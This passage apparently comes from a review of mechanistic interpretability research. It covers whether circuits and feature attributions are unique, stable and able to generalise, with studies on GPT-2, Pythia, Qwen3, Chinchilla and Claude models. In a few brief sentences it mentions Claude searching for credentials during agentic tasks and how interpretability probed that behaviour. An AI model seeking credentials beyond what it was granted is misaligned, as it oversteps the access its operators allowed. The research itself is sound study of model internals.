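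Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. In one circuit, a neuron's activation was lowest when both inputs were 1, higher when only one was, and highest when neither was. The neuron computes "not both" if activations above −0.003 count as 1, and "neither" if the cut-off is 0.321. Describing it as counting the 1s would cover both labels. Two other explanations of this circuit disagree only about what the output neuron would do if both neurons feeding it were 0, which no input causes.

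### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They searched for a small set of connections that could complete the gift sentences with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common, and both always scored the right name above the wrong one. After 20 searches, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 were in every circuit. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5–11% and were at least 91% accurate.

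Chen and colleagues argue that we should expect such alternatives in a large network, because many connections each contribute a little and many different subsets of them together contribute enough to perform the task. They conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active at once. But when they removed either circuit, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing, even though the other circuit was almost entirely intact. Independent mechanisms wouldn't behave like this unless the few connections they shared were crucial. The result looks more like one computation spread over many connections, where various small subsets of those connections can pass the test.

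The test is also fairly easy to pass, because it compares only two names. The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found has three connections and is right 86.7% of the time. It passes the words through the first MLP to one late attention head, and then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of any name it attends to. In this circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so the head probably attends evenly and lowers the score of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice. That would give the right answer while skipping most of the steps that Wang and colleagues traced.

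### How many neurons it takes to change an answer

In a demonstration from Cammarata's essay on neurons, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but said "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons. This shows that the group affects the answer, but not how many of the 18 are necessary or whether other neurons could have the same effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) investigates these questions in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

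Yavuz used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set their activations to those from a question about the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

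Such alternatives were more common when the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the finding is exploratory, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5:

| Lead of the right answer | Neurons needed to reverse it | Two separate groups possible? |
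|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | Yes, using 10 of the 12 |
| 4 | 9 | No, any two groups share at least 6 |

In this example, many subsets of neurons can change the answer, but only one list of shares is correct, 0.5 for each neuron. Attribution can therefore be unique even when the circuit is not. The effects in Yavuz's experiments were fairly close to additive, with a scaled sum of single-neuron effects explaining 84–90% of the variation between subsets.

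Shares still depend on the type of knockout. In a separate study of questions about capital cities, Yavuz set 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero, which reduced the right answer's lead by 27%. Replacing the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital-city questions had almost no effect, so the two knockouts would give these neurons very different shares. Zeroing removed a constant signal that the replacement left in place, because the activations were nearly the same for every question.

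### Whether the alternatives are interchangeable

If different circuits do the same thing, it may not matter which one a method finds. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about this.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia models a list of words that ended by repeating its first five words. The models had to predict the word that had followed those five the first time. The researchers varied how common the words were and used ACDC to find a circuit for each condition. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) instead varied the method, combining different settings for seven choices that researchers have to make, including how to score connections, what to replace activations with and how to measure performance. Every setting came from published software or research.

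| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models, 70M to 1.4B | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying a word from earlier in a list | Gift sentences |
| What varied | How common the words were, and the sample | Seven choices of method |
| Circuits compared | 75 | 7,561 |
| Overlap of two circuits | 37–80% on average, depending on the model | 4% for the median pair |
| Conclusion | Interchangeable | Not interchangeable |

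Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in the circuits for every condition, then added those found only for words of one frequency, such as rare words. The added connections improved accuracy in the other conditions 81–97% as much as for words of that frequency, which suggests they weren't specialised. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests did detect separate mechanisms in small transformers that the researchers trained to follow two rules using different parts of the network.

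But the circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. They didn't test for specialisation at particular word positions or among features within a component.

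Mahale converted each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, describing the circuit's size and the layers it mainly used. The statements for two circuits differed 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to a large circuit in the early layers, and the next most common to a small one in the late layers. Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, statements about layers alone differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits.

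Mahale tested whether the circuits were interchangeable by checking whether they got the same prompts right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, barely more than expected by chance given how often each was right (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Mahale takes this as evidence against Bayat Makou and colleagues' account.

Mahale's results are stronger evidence that current methods produce inconsistent explanations than that the model has many mechanisms. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the least accurate sizes were right about 51% of the time. We shouldn't expect circuits that are guessing to agree. Kappa was also low for large circuits, even though they were right up to 95% of the time and agreed on up to 92% of prompts. But the full model gets nearly all these prompts right, so the low kappa mainly shows that the circuits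 make different mistakes when imitating it. They could still reach their right answers in the same way.

### A flexible enough mapping fits any algorithm

Distributed alignment search learns a mapping from a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm, such as a variable for which name occurs twice. If changing those variables in the network always has the predicted effect, researchers conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

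*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this conclusion means nothing if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose four prompts produce activations of 0.13, 0.58, 0.22 and 0.91. A mapping can record that the first and third mean "Mary comes first" and the others mean "John comes first", even if the network never uses this information. To change the variable, the mapping can look up an activation that produces the required output, so the explanation credits the network with a computation that the mapping performs.

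The proof assumes that every input produces a distinct activation at each layer, that every output can be produced by some activation at each layer, that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm, and that it solves the task. The last assumption wasn't needed in experiments. With a small neural network as the mapping, Pythia models with random weights matched an algorithm for the task with 100% accuracy, even though they can't complete the gift sentences.

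Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations, which are much less flexible. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the match under rotation roughly tracked the model's performance as it learned the task. This suggests that rotations detect something about the network, though the match was sometimes better than the model's performance. In another experiment, the flexible mapping failed on names it had not seen in training.

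In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the proof. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any mapping that gives this kind of control, but they don't think every such claim explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If we think the child compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the results, we can predict that the child will succeed with new pictures. We can't make such a prediction from a mapping that depends on a list of known cases.

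Geiger and colleagues therefore recommend restricting mappings to ones that reflect how the system works, but they don't claim to know the right restriction. Linear mappings have worked well for language models, though small networks trained on other tasks sometimes represent information in non-linear ways. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) considers another restriction, in which each concept must come from its own block of coordinates. If the network doesn't follow a restriction, that restriction could exclude the true explanation.

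### What to do about several explanations

When a behaviour has several explanations, one response is to accept them all. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If two explanations both let engineers predict and control a model, it may not matter which they use. This is reasonable for steering, but less so for an audit in which one explanation attributes the behaviour to the early layers and another to the late ones.

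Another response is to look for what the explanations have in common. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a search and keeping the connections that appear in most of the results. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) simplifies circuits into chains of abstract representations, which researchers can then compare. For attribution, this could mean giving shares to groups of features instead of individual ones. But the shared description may be too general to be useful. For example, all 45,500 explanations of the small network describe it as computing XOR, which researchers already knew before the search.

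Researchers could also add criteria that rule out more of the candidates. Simplicity is an obvious one, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that it is enough, and ask why a completely different explanation should be rejected just because it uses one more neuron. Requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's behaviour seems more promising. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when circuits only had to favour the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial tests are stricter still, and might eliminate many circuits that work only when the rest of the model is switched off.

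### What would settle the question

Researchers could collect explanations of one behaviour in one model from many different methods, then put them through increasingly strict tests. Each explanation would have to match the model's full output on individual prompts, hold up under adversarial knockouts and predict the results of interventions not used to find it. If the explanations that passed became more alike as the tests got stricter, that would be good evidence for a single correct explanation. If they remained different but made the same predictions about every possible intervention, no experiment could distinguish them, and choosing between them would be a matter of convention.

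For general feature attribution, the more direct test is to compare the share of a behaviour that each method assigns to each feature. The studies of GPT-2 and Pythia mostly compared which connections were included in a circuit. If many scores are close to the cut-off, two methods can include different connections even when they give every connection nearly the same score. Researchers could fix the features, the measure and the replacement values, then check whether independent methods agree on each feature's share. Agreement would show that the question has a definite answer once those choices are made. Because dictionaries can vary between training runs, researchers would then have to repeat the comparison with different sets of features to find out how much the answer depends on the choices.

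## Do explanations hold beyond the prompts they were found on?

Researchers usually find a circuit using a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, then describe it as the way the model does a task. That description assumes the circuit also explains how the model handles all the prompts they didn't try. Even a unique explanation confirmed by careful knockouts would contribute little to general feature attribution if it held only for the prompts used to find it.

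### From one example to the next

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether the same parts of a model matter across examples of a task, and whether those parts matter more for that task than for others. They used six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the gift sentences and school science questions. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had 2 to 4 billion parameters.

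For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every part with EAP-IG or relevance patching and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They did this first with whole heads and MLPs as the parts, then with single neurons.

| | Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
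|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by knocking out a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The same heads and MLPs kept recurring, but knocking out another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as knocking out its own. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of these were whole MLPs, which probably do general work that every task needs. Only addition clearly depended on components of its own. Knocking out the components found only in addition's circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy at addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

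Neurons showed the reverse pattern. Most tasks depended heavily on their own neurons (the gift sentences were an exception), but few of those neurons recurred across examples. In a model with 300,000 neurons, each example's circuit would have 30,000, and only about 1,200 of them would belong to the task's circuit. Some variation is expected, since two science questions require different facts. Fixing each circuit's size at 10% of the neurons also brings in many with tiny scores, whose ranking may be mostly noise. Li and Subramani also tried features from sparse autoencoders in one Gemma model. These were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

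These results are a serious problem for explaining each task with one circuit. They matter less for general attribution, which could name different neurons for every input as long as each neuron played the same role wherever it appeared. Li and Subramani didn't test whether neurons keep the same role, but they found that the scoring method could affect the circuit more than the task did. EAP-IG's and relevance patching's circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task overlapped by 23%, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

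### New samples and new wording

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with 1 billion parameters, then changed the prompts and searched again. When they drew new samples from the same set of prompts, with repeats allowed, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of their connections on average. The average was 79% with new prompts of the same kind and 80% with paraphrased prompts.

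Paraphrasing therefore changed the circuits less than resampling did. The comparison is not quite fair, because Méloux and colleagues paraphrased prompts for only two of their three tasks.

Part of the instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching a connection varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its average. The standard deviation of gradient estimates often exceeded their average. Averaging over many prompts should cancel out much of this variation. With 100 prompts, the average exact effect would typically be off by about 5% (0.5 / √100).

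Circuits can still change when scores lie close to the cut-off, and each change lowers the overlap more in a small circuit. If two circuits have six connections each and differ in one, they share five of the seven distinct connections, or 71%. Some of the Llama circuits were this small. On the gift sentences, the circuits from one Llama model also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were poor explanations. Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling at least 100 times, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 80%.

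Averaging over prompts can hide larger differences. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost never across groups.

Wu and colleagues scored connections with CEAP, their refinement of EAP-IG. Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first half of the path between two prompts and by 3 in the second half, while the output's slope is 2.0 in the first half and 0.5 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the average slope, which gives 4 × 1.25 = 5. CEAP multiplies each rise by its own slope and adds the results, which gives 1 × 2.0 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's under resampling,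 but the differences between templates remained.

Some researchers conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. In one test, a circuit made the model favour plural verbs in one sentence but singular verbs when they patched it into another. Training models with few connections did not clearly help. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks.

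Wu and colleagues suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. A circuit would then cover its whole task by definition, but researchers would have to examine how the model processes a new prompt before they could tell whether it belonged to the task.

### Certified circuits

A circuit that changes with the sample may reflect accidents of the sample. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove these accidents by keeping only the parts that a search finds repeatedly:

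1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run any circuit-finding method on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
3. Keep a part if the method selects it in more than a fraction τ of the runs, after allowing for sampling error. Leave out all other parts.

The result comes with a guarantee that covers up to r changes to the dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example:

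r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Anani and colleagues' main experiments on image models used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. To see why the guarantee works, suppose someone adds an example that always makes the method reject a certain part. The example survives deletion in 40% of runs. In the other 60%, the method still selects the part 95% of the time, so the part gets at least 57% of the votes. That is a majority, but too small to certify the part again. The formula therefore guarantees only that the majority vote stays the same, which is weaker than the paper's claim that the certified circuit stays the same.

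Covering five changes with the same τ would require deleting about 89% of the examples in each run, so it works only with large datasets. The 1,000 searches take only about 2.4 times as long as one because they reuse saved results.

The guarantee covers which parts the search selects, not how the circuit behaves on a new prompt. Paraphrasing every prompt in a set of 100 would count as 100 changes. Anani and colleagues tested new prompts separately in GPT-2 small, the only language model they used. On gift sentences like those used in the search, certified circuits reached their best accuracy with 13% of the model's connections, compared with 30% for ordinary circuits. On a shifted set of gift sentences, the figures were 49% and 80%. Certification helped, but a circuit with half of the model's connections is hardly an explanation a person could read.

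The most dramatic results come from image models and need caution. On one set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. But each circuit was tested only on pictures of the one class of object it was for, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles. The circuits also don't explain what the model does on the photographs that they get right and it gets wrong.

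### Larger models

Some behaviours appear only in large models, so researchers can't study them in small ones. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, chooses the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a version with 7 billion parameters did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing among four options.

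They found 45 heads and MLPs that provided 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. Copying the activations of all 45 from one question into another mostly made the model give the first question's answer. Some of the heads attended to the right letter and copied it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these heads look for "the Nth item in a list", and found three dimensions in each head's queries and keys that seemed to carry this information. On ordinary questions, using only those dimensions worked as well as using all of them. They then changed the prompts:

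| Change to the prompt | Result using only the three dimensions |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between the options, or no introductory sentence | Little difference |
| Random letters instead of A, B, C and D | A third to a half of the expected improvement in loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 instead of letters | No clear test, because the full model also did badly |

The explanation was therefore only partly right about prompts that a person would consider the same task.

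Researchers have since run interventions to test mechanisms in other large models. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports activation patching in Gemma 2 27B, and Lindsey and colleagues tested their attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published. Anthropic has also changed single features in frontier models such as Claude Mythos Preview, though this tests less than a whole circuit. Interventions clearly work at this scale, but coverage has improved less. Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Size may also make circuits less stable. Méloux and colleagues found more variation in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, but these models also differ in other ways.

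### Reasoning over many steps

Most of these experiments explain a single next word, but current models write long chains of reasoning, and agents also run programs, search the web and act on the results. Each word the model writes becomes input for every later word, so an early cause can affect the outcome through thousands of intervening words.

Suppose a researcher knocks out a feature while a model solves a long maths problem. Once the knockout changes one word, the new solution and the original are different texts, and it no longer makes sense to compare them position by position. The researcher could instead make the model read the original solution with the feature switched off, and record how much less likely each word becomes. This method misses any effect the feature has on later words by changing earlier ones.

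Letting the model write freely includes every effect of the feature, but the results vary from run to run. For one feature and one problem, a researcher would need about 1,600 runs with the feature and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 50% to 45%.

Small effects can also build up. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps, and a knockout lowers the chance of getting each one right from 90% to 80%. The chance of a correct solution falls from 12% to 1%, which no attribution for a single step would show.

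What an agent does next may depend on something outside the network, such as a web page or an error message. Researchers can't calculate gradients through a web server, and the page may have changed by the second run. They can still change one feature in the model and count how often the agent does a particular thing, as Anthropic did with Claude's searches for credentials, but someone has to notice the behaviour and choose the feature first.

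*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that tests whether internal evidence about multi-step reasoning can be used to predict anything new. Entrants receive an olympiad maths problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will still be right when the organisers alter the problem, for example by changing a triangle's side lengths.

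The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on its activations was right 58% of the time (±8 points), and a classifier based on its confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time (±10 points). Guessing would score 50%. The signal is weak, and neither method identifies which features or steps make a solution fragile.

### Why a share doesn't predict nearby behaviour

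Some limits come from the scores themselves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies input-attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the model's output on that input minus its average output on a baseline, such as an all-black image. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

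With only one feature, x, completeness fixes the score as the output at x minus the output at the baseline. Take x = 1, a baseline of 0, and three possible models:

- Model A outputs x.
- Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls at the same rate.
- Model C rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays flat.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
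| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score of x is the same in all three models, although a small increase in x raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any two ways a model might behave near an input, there are two models, one behaving each way, that get the same score. A test that uses only the score therefore can't beat guessing in the worst case, because its lowest rate of correct detections is no higher than its highest rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest, and that the possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and are made of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks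 meet this last condition.

A worst-case proof doesn't show that the scores fail on the models people actually train. But Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

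The reliable alternative is to rerun the model on changed inputs, which can take many runs. By one calculation, about 20,000 runs for ten features would detect at least 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features alters the output by more than 1%. This assumes the output can't change faster than the input.

The theorems are about inputs, but the argument largely applies to internal features too, because the part of a network after a given layer is a function of that layer's features and is usually complicated enough to fit the assumptions. If a complete and linear method gives a feature 40% of the credit for an answer, we can't tell from that figure alone whether strengthening the feature slightly would make the answer more likely. In Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the feature for risky code contributed to the search for credentials, yet amplifying it made the model search for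 them less often.

General attribution may still be possible. The theorems apply to someone who sees only the scores, while interpretability researchers can also read the weights and intervene. Training may also rule out many of the functions that the proof relies on.

### Forecasting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast a model's behaviour from its internals. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules gave the right answer on every training example. One checks that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and the other that the brackets are properly nested. The rules disagree on a string such as "))((", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested. All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they differed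 in which rule they followed on strings like this one.

The researchers used only familiar strings to look for heads whose attention marked the places where closing brackets outnumbered the opening ones so far. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Knockouts showed that some of these heads worked against the nesting rule, and that a head's effect on familiar strings correlated only weakly with its effect on unfamiliar ones. Observation therefore predicted behaviour better than a simple causal account would have, but the models were tiny and the possible rules were known in advance.

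A few models judged the unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone, a rule they did not follow on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect the rule was left over from early in training. Knockouts on familiar prompts could easily miss such a mechanism because it has no detectable effect there. This is one reason some researchers want to derive explanations from the weights.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) is more favourable to causal methods. It identifies the features that produce right answers on familiar prompts, then checks whether the model uses them in the same way on a new prompt. According to Li and colleagues, the paper found that causal features predicted errors better than non-causal ones. But the check requires running the model on each new prompt, so it is closer to monitoring than to forecasting.

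### Predictions registered in advance

Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. The most direct way to test whether an explanation generalises would be to register its predictions before anyone runs the model on new prompts. One team could explain a behaviour using any prompts it liked, then publish its predictions for new ones, including which features would matter, how much each knockout would change the output, and where the model would fail. A second team, which had not seen the explanation, would write the new prompts. These could start with paraphrases and move on to new topics, other languages and longer tasks.

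To show that the explanation adds anything, its predictions would have to be more accurate than those of someone who had seen only the model's answers to the original prompts. If the predictions stayed accurate as the prompts became less like the original ones, researchers would have good reason to think the approach could become general. If they failed on paraphrases, researchers could still use attribution to investigate single incidents, but would have to repeat the analysis for every prompt.

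Passing such a test would not rule out a hidden mechanism for behaving badly, because the second team might never write the prompt that triggers it. Formal verification would prove that a model behaves as required on every input of a given kind, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) places it well beyond current methods for large, general systems.
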